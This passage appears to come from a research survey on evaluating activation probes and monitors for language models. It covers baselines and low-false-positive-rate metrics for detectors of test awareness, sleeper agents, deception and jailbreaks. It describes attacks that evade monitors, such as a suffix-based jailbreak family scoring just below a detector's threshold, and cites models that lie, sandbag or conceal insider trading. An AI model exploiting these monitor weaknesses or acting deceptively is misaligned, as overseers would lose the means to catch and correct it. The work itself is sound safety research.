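Noël applied this kind of baseline to scores that Archit Manek published in 2026 for probes meant to detect awareness of being tested in four Qwen2.5 models. Each score was the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 across all layers, so a score of 0.19 means a folded AUROC of 0.69 at the best layer.

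Manek computed each direction from 204 pairs of prompts by averaging the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair. Noël used the same pairs and method but chose at random which prompt in each pair counted as positive, and repeated this 200 times. The resulting directions have no consistent meaning. Manek's notebook contained two prompt formats, with no record of which had produced the published scores, so Noël tried both.

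Across the eight combinations of model and format, the average content-free direction scored between 70% and 116% of the published score. This baseline was higher than the published score in two of the eight, both with the largest model (0.220 and 0.203, against a published 0.190). For the smallest model, the published score of 0.211 was 2.07 standard deviations above the baseline in one format (0.148) but only 0.18 standard deviations above it in the other (0.206).

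With a threshold of two standard deviations above the baseline, one model passed in the first format and two others passed in the second. A comparison between these models would therefore depend on an undocumented formatting choice, though Noël does not conclude that the probes detect nothing.

Another published result held up better. Chaudhary and colleagues reported in 2025 that larger models score higher on this measure, with a correlation of 0.600 between score and size across 15 models. Noël estimated how much of each score came from choosing the best layer and subtracted it. This amount was typically 30% of the score but hardly depended on model size, so the correlation fell only to 0.561. The correction covers only layer choice. Testing content-free directions too would have required the original contrast prompts and new runs of all 15 models, some with 70 billion parameters.

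The best layer was much less certain than the score. When Noël resampled the test prompts for Manek's models, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. Several layers had almost the same AUROC, so small changes in the test set decided which layer scored highest.

Researchers also choose the wording of the prompts that define a probe. Noël wrote six announcements of a test and six of ordinary use, and combined them into 36 directions, keeping the tasks identical. Across the four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94 depending on the direction, and was positive for 21 of the 36. Four models is a small sample, but the trend for a given wording was fairly stable when Noël split the test prompts in half. A researcher who tries several wordings and keeps the best should also try several baselines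 and keep the best, or report the results for every wording.

### Permuted labels

A permuted-label baseline comes from shuffling the labels in the trained probe's training data, fitting a new probe by the same recipe, scoring it on the test cases with their real labels, and repeating this many times. If the classes are balanced and the probe is a difference of class means, the symmetry argument for random weights applies too, so only the spread of the AUROCs is informative.

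AUROCs can spread much more widely for probes fitted to shuffled labels than for probes with random weights. Random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, while a probe fitted to shuffled labels points mostly along directions in which the training activations vary a lot, such as length or topic. If the test classes also differ in length or topic, many shuffled-label probes will separate them by accident. A trained probe that beats this baseline must have learned something from its labels, although that may still be the topic.

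The shuffle should keep related cases together. *Refit the Probe* moves the labels of whole sequences at once, so the order of labels within a sequence stays realistic.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten such shuffles for each task, on models that solve small symbolic puzzles. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, the average accuracy with shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502. The real probes reached at least 0.9997, so the exact choice of baseline hardly matters here.

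### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed the separate problem that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

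| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved this mostly by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

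Control labels have to be attached to something that recurs in the test data, such as words. Most prompts in a safety dataset appear only once, so a random label for each prompt would give a test AUROC near 0.5 however much the probe memorised. Random labels for templates, topics or positions in a text work better.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses stricter baselines for probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might only detect position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which leaves position as the only usable cue. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than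 the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A good score on a control task doesn't always mean the probe is too flexible. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model, and the probe scored 74.5% on the random parts of speech. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random labels leave nothing for a probe to find in the activations. Activations usually record which word is present, so a probe can easily learn a random label that depends on the word.

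### Random sign flips of contrast pairs

Noël's baseline, which swaps the two members of random pairs, is a stricter variant of the permuted-label baseline because it keeps each pair intact. It can be too strict, though. If all the pairs differ in exactly the same way, any random set of swaps gives a shorter version of the real direction or its opposite, unless the swaps cancel exactly. AUROC ignores length, so after folding, the baseline would always equal the probe's own score, even if the probe were perfect.

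*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much of the real direction remains after random flips. It studied steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour, but the geometry is the same for probes. Using 128 pairs of prompts for Qwen3-14B, the study made 320 directions with random flips and 320 with random weights. It found that 25.3% of the flipped directions had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real one, compared with none of the directions with random weights.

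More pairs do not solve the problem. With n pairs, random flips shrink the part that all pairs share by a factor of about √n, but the rest of the vector shrinks by the same factor. Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is approximately

A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u)/(root mean square of |dᵢ|)

where dᵢ is the difference in activations for pair i and u is the real direction, scaled to length 1. A is close to 1 if the pairs all differ in the same way and close to 0 if they mostly differ in their own ways. For these 128 pairs it was 0.606, and the measured standard deviation was 0.577.

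Four of the 320 flipped directions changed the model's behaviour more than the real direction did, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. This is evidence that similar directions have similar effects, but it is little evidence about unrelated directions. Luo and colleagues still consider the test valid if either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one. They recommend reporting A and the spread of the cosines alongside the test result, which requires no extra model runs.

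This matters less for the reanalysis of Manek's scores than for Noël's own prompts. Noël found that a direction built from one of Manek's pairs had a cosine of only 0.138 with the full direction, so flipping pairs probably removed most of that direction. For Noël's prompts the cosine was 0.9925, so flipping those pairs would give a baseline that almost no probe could beat.

### Classifiers that read only the text

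A bag-of-words classifier counts the words in a text and gives each word a weight, without using any activations. Noël trained one with a 725-word vocabulary on the 400 prompts used to study test awareness, and its cross-validated AUROC was 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Over 20 random shuffles of the labels, the same procedure gave 0.515 ± 0.046, close enough to 0.5 to suggest that the cross-validation had no leak. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

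Many safety datasets are almost as easy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreaks for a classifier based on TF-IDF, a form of word counting that gives less weight to common words. For sycophancy, where a model flatters the user or agrees too readily, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that the same kind of classifier reached 0.84 and 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.91 and 0.97 for Gemma 3 12B. Activation probes beat it by 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 for Gemma. A Gemma probe with an AUROC of 0.98 would look excellent against a random baseline of 0.5, but it would beat a TF-IDF baseline of 0.97 by only 0.01.

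Some targets are hard to detect from the words alone. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the moment in a model's written reasoning when the model becomes committed to deceiving someone. Baselines using word counts from the latest sentence, or from all the reasoning so far, scored close to chance, while activations carried a useful signal.

Noël agrees that the comparison favours the text classifier, which learned from labelled prompts in the same collection as the test cases, while the probes came from other prompts and never had those labels. Noël does not claim that the classifier is better than the probes. Its AUROC of 0.993 means that a probe could also score very high on this test set by responding to format and vocabulary. A high AUROC there is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects awareness, though this doesn't prove that any particular probe relies on format and vocabulary.

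For a fair comparison, the text classifier and the probe need the same training data, the same number of labels, and the same new test cases. The number of labels matters because it can change the AUROC. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the toxicity classifier's AUROC was 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts and 0.836 with 500. If the text classifier does as well as the probe on new kinds of text, we need not assume that the probe detects anything deeper than vocabulary.

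If the text classifier does worse than the probe, that shows only that word counts alone don't explain the probe's AUROC. A model computes its activations from the text, so a stronger text classifier, such as another language model, might find the same cues there. This doesn't apply when the probe targets a property of the model itself, such as whether its weights encode an answer when its output is "I don't know." For someone who only wants to block harmful requests, it doesn't matter whether the probe relies on cues in the text, and a text classifier that does equally well is an alternative with its own drawbacks.

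### Removing a single cue

Deleting a suspected cue is another way to test whether a probe relies on it. In one audit, a probe trained to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored had an AUROC of 1.00. The prompts for the two classes differed in a tag identifying the type of user. Without the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Deleting a random stretch of text of the same length barely changed the AUROC, so damage to the prompt alone did not explain the drop.

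Deleting the tag reduced the probe's AUROC to 0.50, but that doesn't establish the researcher's conclusion that the probe detected the tag and not the model's belief. The model needed the tag to work out whether it was being monitored, so a probe that detected the belief would also have fallen to 0.50. A better test would keep the tags and change the rest of the prompt so that the other kind of user is the monitored one. The probe's ranking of the prompts would stay the same if it detects the tag and reverse if it detects the belief.

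The same researcher tested a direction linked to refusing harmful requests, using harmful and harmless prompts that contained the same alarming words. The direction had an AUROC of 0.97, while simple text statistics stayed below 0.60. The researcher chose the best of five layers using the same test data, but the top three layers scored 0.95, 0.967 and 0.967, so the choice made little difference.

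### The model before the behaviour was trained in

When researchers have deliberately trained a behaviour into a model, they can run the same texts through the original model. Anthropic did this with its sleeper agents, and probes built by the same method on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training did not separate the 2023 prompts from the 2024 ones at all. The difference in the text was therefore not enough for the probes to work, so the training must have created what they detect, possibly as the artefact mentioned earlier.

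Al Zami and colleagues used this control on models fine-tuned to lie. One version of Llama gives false answers when a certain greeting appears. Their direction, built from questions a model can and cannot answer, had an AUROC of 0.943 on these lies, above the random band's edge of 0.922. But the direction also scored 0.937 when the original Llama read the same conversations, above an edge of 0.911. Because the greeting is visible in the text, this fine-tune can't be used to test whether the direction detects a hidden state.

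Another version has learned the user's gender but denies knowing it. For this version, the direction scored 0.861 in the fine-tuned model (edge 0.824) and 0.629 in the original. This is better evidence, though the margin is small, the lies and honest answers differ in topic, and the result did not repeat on Mistral, where the direction scored 0.440.

### Unrelated questions and random roles

A useful baseline for a probe built from a particular contrast is a probe built the same way from an irrelevant contrast. Anthropic replaced its questions about danger with yes-or-no questions whose answers are unknown or ambiguous. The resulting probes were generally much worse, though a few had some signal. Anthropic did not decide afterwards which answer should count as dangerous. Folding the scores would have done that, and made the ambiguous questions look better. Probes built from questions with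 an obvious answer did nearly as well as those built from questions about danger. So an arbitrary yes-or-no contrast is not enough to build a good probe, but a contrast between a true and a false answer may be.

Al Zami and colleagues used a similar baseline for directions built from role-play. They drew 35 roles at random from a public list of 274 and had the model play them, using the same questions, judge and filters as for the roles they had designed. They then split the random roles in 99 different ways into groups of the same sizes as the deceptive and honest groups.

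| Test on Llama | Designed roles | Random roles, median | Random roles, 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer between datasets | 0.916 | 0.524 | 0.828 |
| Mean over five datasets | 0.899 | 0.609 | 0.814 |
| Held-out lies | 0.977 | 0.804 | 0.955 |
| False denials of knowledge | 0.912 | 0.648 | 0.938 |

The designed roles clearly beat the random ones on the first three tests but not on the false denials. On the held-out lies, a score of 0.90 would have been unremarkable, although far above 0.5. The median for random groups should be near 0.5, because swapping two groups of nearly equal size reverses the direction. Medians as high as 0.804 suggest that some step, perhaps a choice of sign, favoured high values.

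Random roles can also serve as a baseline for an improvement. Adding ten new roles to an earlier set raised the mean over the five datasets by 0.101, but this gain may not come from the choice of roles. When Al Zami and colleagues added ten random roles to random sets, about one in six gained as much. All these comparisons use a single draw of 35 roles, so another draw could change the percentiles somewhat.

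### Lies and honest replies in the same words

Restricting the test cases can do the same job as matched pairs without requiring new cases. Al Zami and colleagues tested a direction based on roles that pretend not to know things. It had an AUROC of 0.919 on Llama's full set of false denials and honest replies. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers, it caught 88% of the lies. However, it also flagged 95% of the honest denials and almost none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge, so it was detecting denials rather than lies.

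On the replies with identical wording, none of the three main role-play directions scored above the random band on Llama. Restricting the wording didn't have the same effect on Mistral, where one of the three scored 0.784, above the band's upper edge of 0.755. The direction built from known and unknown answers scored above the band on Llama, Mistral (0.840) and, narrowly, Qwen (0.602 against 0.584), but not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available.

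One can also keep all the replies and remove the wording from the direction. Al Zami and colleagues computed the average difference in activations between a denial and a claim of knowledge, then removed that component from the direction built from known and unknown answers. The direction's AUROC fell from 0.865 to 0.349 on all the replies but changed by at most 0.001 on the identical replies. The 0.865 therefore came largely from the wording. The result on identical replies did not, though the topic of the question could still explain it.

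### Which baseline fits which claim

Testing random weights with the same choice of sign and layer as the probe takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to leave this baseline out. Which other baselines to include depends on what someone wants to claim about the probe. A test in this table rules out an explanation only if the probe clearly beats the baseline or keeps its AUROC under the restriction.

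| Baseline | Explanation ruled out | Explanation left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with the same choice of sign and layer | Most directions would score as high | Directions fitted to similar texts would score as high |
| Permuted training labels | The recipe and the training texts are enough without the labels | A cue that goes along with the label, such as topic |
| Control task | The probe memorises words, templates or positions | A cue that goes along with the real label |
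| Random sign flips of pairs | The pairs give a high score whichever member counts as positive | Another property that differs consistently within pairs |
| Text-only classifier with the same training data | Word counts or length are enough | Tone, meaning and other cues in the text |
| Deleting one cue | The probe depends on that cue | Any other cue in the prompt |
| The model before the behaviour was trained in | The text alone separates the classes | Side effects of the training |
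| Unrelated yes-or-no questions | Any yes-or-no contrast would do | A broader contrast, such as true against false |
| Random roles | Any role-play contrast would do | Other traits that the chosen roles share, such as style |
| Replies in the same words | The wording of the reply | The topic of the question |

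## Detection at low false positive rates

A developer who screens millions of harmless requests can rarely accept false alarms on more than 1% of them, and the limit is often far lower. A probe's performance in that range has almost no effect on its AUROC, so a probe can beat every baseline in the previous section and still be useless as an alarm.

The ROC curve plots TPR against FPR from 0 to 1, so the area under it is the average TPR over all false positive rates, weighted equally. Half of that weight goes to thresholds nobody would use, because they flag more than half of all harmless cases. The strip below an FPR of 1% is 0.01 wide and at most 1 high, so it adds at most 0.01 to the AUROC. The strip below 0.1% adds at most 0.001.

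Suppose a probe is tested on harmful cases and 1,000 harmless ones. Ten harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 990 score lower than every harmful case. The AUROC is 0.99, but at any FPR below 1% the probe catches no harmful cases. A second probe scores 60% of the harmful cases above every harmless one and ranks the rest randomly among the harmless cases. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, but it catches 60% of the harmful cases with no false positives.

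### What an AUROC implies for bell-shaped scores

Most probes are less extreme than these two. The model with two bell curves of equal width gives a rough idea of what to expect. If we measure scores in standard deviations from the mean of the harmless cases, a threshold with an FPR of 1% lies at 2.326, because 1% of a bell curve lies above that point. For 0.1% it lies at 3.090. The harmful scores are centred at d′, so

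TPR = Φ(d′ − z), with d′ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where z is the position of the threshold and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An AUROC of 0.90 gives d′ = 1.812. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR is Φ(1.812 − 2.326) = Φ(−0.514), or about 30%.

| AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

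Under this model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 misses one in six harmful cases at an FPR of 1% and two in five at 0.1%. Catching 95% of harmful cases at an FPR of 0.1% would require an AUROC of about 0.9996, and few test sets are large enough to distinguish that from 0.998.

### Three probes with an AUROC of 0.90

The equal widths are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on them. Suppose that the harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the harmful scores have a standard deviation of s. To keep the AUROC at 0.90, the gap between the class means must be 1.282 × √(1 + s²), and the TPR becomes Φ((gap − z)/s). Here are three probes with s = 2, 1 and 0.5:

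| Spread of harmful scores | Gap | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 50% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.87 | 46% | 61% | 79% | 92% |
| 1 | 1.81 | 10% | 30% | 70% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.05% | 4% | 62% | 99.8% |

At an FPR of 1%, the probe with the widest spread of harmful scores catches about 16 times as many harmful cases as the one with the narrowest. The widest probe scores some harmful cases far above any harmless one and misses others almost entirely. The narrowest, with a spread of 0.5, scores nearly every harmful case a little above a typical harmless one, but hardly any above the cutoff that 1% of harmless cases exceed. It compensates at high false positive rates, where it catches nearly every harmful case.

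The spread is likely to be narrow when the harmful cases resemble each other, for example because they all come from one attack template. A mixed collection of harmful requests will usually have a wider spread.

### What published detectors catch

The equal-width model does fairly well on broad test sets. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) tested three kinds of probe for harmful requests on 12 small open models and compared them with four published safety classifiers on the same prompts. The table compares those results with those of McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes, which had an AUROC of 0.91. The third column shows what the equal-width model predicts from the AUROC alone.

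| Detector | AUROC | Predicted TPR at 1% FPR | Measured TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes probes | 0.91 | 33% | about 43% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 0.939 | 44% | 30% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 55% | 58% |
| Probe using angles | 0.962 | 57% | 61% |
| Difference of class means | 0.975 | 67% | 71% |
| Probe trained to maximise AUROC | 0.982 | 74% | 80% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.994 | 89% | 93% |
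| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 96% | 99.6% |

Llorente-Saguer stresses that the three probes' TPRs differ more than ten times as much as their AUROCs do, and recommends always reporting a measure at a low FPR. But the model predicts most of that difference. When AUROC is close to 1, a small rise in it corresponds to a large gain in separation, and here both measures rank the probes in the same order. ShieldGemma is a better example of a misleading AUROC, because it caught fewer harmful requests than its AUROC would suggest.

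A small drop in AUROC can also accompany a large drop in TPR at a low FPR. Llorente-Saguer applied a direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version. The AUROC was 0.922, only 0.057 lower than with the instruction-tuned version's own direction, but the TPR at 1% FPR fell from 75.1% to 17.5%.

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results for deception. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in settings that included concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety evaluations. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat, the probes caught 95–99% of the deceptive answers. For an AUROC of 0.96, the equal-width model predicts a detection rate of only 56% at that threshold.

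One reason for the gap may be that the two figures use different negatives. The AUROC compares deceptive answers with honest ones, while the 1% false positive rate is measured on chat unrelated to deception. An honest answer about a suspicious trade is probably harder to distinguish from a lie than a recipe is, so the probe could flag far more than 1% of such answers. Despite these results, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider current probes insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

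### A limit on false alarms in an agent

A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic, and the choice can greatly reduce the share of positive cases caught. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, set thresholds on separate calibration cases so that the FPR would be below 5% with 95% confidence. On a test of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined activations with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64% of the positive cases. A monitor that used activations alone had an AUROC of 0.945 and caught 50%.

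These figures are lower than the monitors could achieve at a true FPR of 5%. Only 69 independent negative cases were available for calibration, and the rule set the threshold at the highest score among them. The combined monitor then flagged 0.7% of the negative test cases. At that rate, the equal-width model predicts a TPR of 48%, and the monitor did better, at 64%. Most of the apparent gap between the AUROC and the TPR came from setting the threshold so high.

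Gao's results were worse on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted instructions. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether a single attempt at a task would end with the agent obeying the attack. At the 5% limit, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed at least once. The AUROC counts each attempt separately, whereas the limit applied to whole tasks, each with up to ten attempts. A false alarm on any safe attempt could therefore count as a false alarm for the whole task. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Keeping that chance at 5% per task would require an FPR of about 0.5% per attempt.

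The test was small, with 75 tasks that included a safe attempt and 38 positive tasks, two short of Gao's minimum of 40. It still shows why a false positive rate needs a unit, since 1% per token is a very different requirement from 1% per message or per conversation.

### Attacks that score just below the threshold

Averages over many kinds of attack can hide one that a detector almost never catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on four open chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks. All four detectors read the model's internals. One was a logistic probe, and another, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts.

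One of the families, SAA, attaches a specially designed string of text to a harmful request. The table gives MTK's results on it, with a threshold aimed at a 5% FPR on real users' harmless prompts:

| Model | AUROC on SAA | TPR on SAA | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Mistral | 0.981 | 100% | 4.8% |
| Vicuna | 0.850 | 2.6% | 4.2% |

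For Llama-3, the equal-width model predicts a TPR of about 55% at the measured FPR, but MTK caught one prompt in 500. The attacks had very similar scores, just below the threshold. On Llama-2, raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raised the TPR from 11% to 100%. This is an extreme form of the probe with a spread of 0.5.

The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, which might explain the narrow range. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore made 850 new prompts with a different request in each. MTK still caught only 0.7% of them on Llama-3 and 11.2% on Llama-2. Without the added string, it caught 97% of the same requests on Llama-3 and 94% on Llama-2.

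The logistic probe also missed every SAA prompt on Llama-3, but because it could hardly tell them from harmless prompts at any threshold (AUROC 0.586). A developer checking AUROC would have noticed this failure but not MTK's.

In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a TPR below 20% at the 5% threshold. At the 1% threshold, the logistic probe on Llama-3 had the highest average TPR across the twelve families, at 41.6%, with an average AUROC of 0.938.

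### Thresholds that do not transfer

All of these TPRs depend on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues also set thresholds on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. On Llama-2, the logistic probe's threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless prompts but flagged 19.8% of those in ToxicChat. At that threshold, the probe caught 95.4% of the attacks, averaged over the families, compared with 70.5% when the threshold was set on other ToxicChat prompts. Treating 95.4% as the TPR at a 5% FPR would make the probe seem much better than it was.

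The same thing happened with the other detectors. Thresholds set on Dolly gave an FPR above the 5% target on WildChat, another collection of real conversations, in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Dolly prompts tend to score lower than real ones, and some Dolly prompts had also been used as negatives to train the probe. The small Dolly sample was not the cause, because equally small samples from ToxicChat gave a lower FPR for MTK.

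A threshold can also end up too high. The supervised probe that Al Zami and colleagues tested caught none of Llama's 139 false denials because the threshold, set on ordinary Alpaca answers, was too high. The probe's AUROC on this dataset was 0.936 at the middle layer. At an earlier layer it was 0.967, and the probe again caught none.

The balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR, shows where the threshold fell. It was 0.500 with a TPR of zero, so the FPR must also have been zero, at least to three decimals. Almost every answer in the dataset, honest or not, scored below the threshold, although the probe still ranked most lies above most honest answers.

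Lowering the threshold would therefore catch some of the lies, though probably fewer than an AUROC of 0.936 suggests. Most of the lies deny knowledge, as do 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Among these denials alone, the probe's AUROC is just 0.593. An FPR of 1% allows 20 false alarms. If the 20 highest-scoring honest answers are all denials, the equal-width model predicts that the probe would catch about 24% of the lies that are denials. The same model predicts 43% when applied directly to the AUROC of 0.936.

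To tell the two problems apart, one can compute the TPR twice, first with the threshold from ordinary chat and then with one set on the dataset's own negatives. If the TPR is low in both cases, the probe ranks the cases badly where it matters. If only the first is low, the ranking is good enough and the threshold is in the wrong place. Al Zami and colleagues report both, averaged over five datasets:

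| Detector | Lies caught, own 1% threshold | Lies caught, Alpaca threshold | Honest answers flagged, Alpaca threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 32% | 28% | 3% |
| Direction from role-play | 47% | 41% | 3% |
| Direction from known and unknown answers | 21% | 34% | 23% |
| Sum of the two directions | 38% | 47% | 7% |

The sum catches a larger share of lies than the role-play direction at the Alpaca threshold, but it also flags more than twice as many honest answers. When both have an FPR of 1%, the sum catches fewer lies. A TPR at a transferred threshold is hard to interpret without the actual FPR at that threshold.

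Setting a separate threshold on each dataset is useful for diagnosis but seldom possible in practice. A deployed probe normally has one threshold for all its traffic, so shifts in its scores between settings are a real weakness, even if it ranks examples well within each setting. A developer can instead set the threshold on recent real traffic, which is almost all harmless. A few unlabelled attacks in that traffic hardly affect the threshold at an FPR of 1%, but at 0.01% they could make up most of the highest scores and push the threshold too high.

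### An argument from privacy research

Researchers who study privacy attacks faced the same problem earlier. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular person's data was in a model's training set. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues criticized the field for judging these attacks by AUROC and other averages. An attack that identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses about everyone else is a serious breach, but its AUROC is only 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005. An attack that is very slightly better than guessing for everyone can have the same AUROC while revealing almost nothing about anyone.

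The TPR at a low FPR distinguishes the two attacks. At an FPR of 0.001%, the first attack has a TPR of about 0.1%, a hundred times that of the second. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at fixed low FPRs, such as 0.1% and 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes. The range below 1% takes up only a hundredth of a linear axis, but on a logarithmic axis the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%.

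A researcher with a background in privacy later asked alignment researchers to follow these recommendations, in response to Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents. Nearly all the AUROCs in that work were around 0.99. Anthropic had enlarged the part of the plots below an FPR of 5%, which the researcher welcomed, but readers could estimate the TPR only at an FPR of 1% and not at 0.1%. Anyone with a new probe would therefore have had trouble showing that it was better. Anthropic's team replied with a log-log version of their main plot and a table of TPRs at the suggested false positive rates.

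The analogy with privacy has limits, because a monitor that catches only one harmful request in a thousand would be nearly useless for blocking requests, even if its flags were reliable. A monitor with the same detection rate could still be valuable for finding out whether a model ever deceives its users, if the model does so thousands of times.

### Weaknesses of a fixed FPR and of log-log plots

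The TPR at a fixed FPR is easy to understand and close to what a developer needs, but it is noisy. With 500 harmless test cases, the threshold for an FPR of 1% depends on the five or six highest scores among them. If many harmful cases score near that threshold, changing one or two harmless cases can change the TPR sharply, as in the jump from 11% to 100% on Llama-2. The choice of FPR also matters. In a two-stage system, the first probe may pass 10% of harmless traffic to a second check, so its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is nearly irrelevant. If researchers choose the FPR after seeing the results, they can pick one that favours their own probe.

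A log-log plot avoids that choice by showing all false positive rates. But its left end is estimated from very few harmless cases and can look far more precise than it is. A logarithmic axis also can't show zero, so a probe that catches nothing below some FPR has no curve there. The logarithmic vertical axis makes the difference between a TPR of 0.1% and 1% look as large as the difference between 10% and 100%. This suits privacy attacks, but most safety probes need a high TPR, and a linear vertical axis shows that range better.

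### Partial and log-space AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to some limit on the FPR, such as 10%. Dividing it by the limit gives the average TPR over that range, which runs from 0 to 1. With a limit of 10%, scores unrelated to the labels give an average of 0.05. Some software rescales the result so that chance gives 0.5, so a report should state which version it uses. Partial AUROC is less noisy than the TPR at a single FPR, but it has a milder form of the full AUROC's problem, because with a limit of 10%, nine-tenths of the weight still goes to false positive rates above 1%.

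One can also train a probe to maximise the partial AUROC directly. Gao tried this for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, with the FPR limited to 10%. The AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the threshold set for a 10% FPR, the TPR rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and the measured FPR fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. Selecting by AUROC would therefore have picked the probe that did worse at this threshold. The experiment was exploratory because Gao had already seen the test results. A version aimed at a 5% FPR lowered the TPR from 72% to 57%.

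Log-space AUROC gives equal weight to equal ratios of FPR. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used it to compare probes with separate classifiers for requests about biological weapons. They considered ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates and the TPR at a single FPR too noisy. Their measure averages the TPR over logarithmically spaced false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. As a formula, for a range from a to b,

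log-space AUROC = (1/ln(b/a)) × ∫ TPR(f)/f df

where f is the FPR. Half of the weight goes to the range from 0.1% to 1% and half to the range from 1% to 10%. These are the values for the three probes with an AUROC of 0.90:

| Spread of harmful scores | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | Partial AUROC up to 10% | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
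| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Scores unrelated to the labels | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The probes rank in the same order on all three low-FPR measures. Chance is about 0.02 for log-space AUROC, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUROC, so a log-space value of 0.34 is well above chance.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports log-space AUROC alongside ordinary AUROC and the TPR at 1% FPR. On Llama 3.1 8B, it compares a new probe with an earlier one that takes the maximum of rolling averages. Averaged over two biology test sets, the new probe had an AUROC of 0.982 and a log-space AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.958 and 0.56 for the earlier probe. On the harder test set, which consists of biology conversations, log-space AUROC was 0.68 for the new probe and 0.20 for the earlier one.

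A log-space AUROC doesn't measure how many harmful cases a probe would catch at any usable threshold, and its value depends on the FPR range chosen. It also needs enough harmless cases to cover that range. One of the chemistry test sets used by He and colleagues has only 50 harmless cases, so the lowest FPR above zero is 2%. About 65% of the logarithmic range from 0.1% to 10% lies below that, so most of the log-space AUROC depends on how many harmful cases score above the highest-scoring harmless one.

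### Random probes at a low FPR

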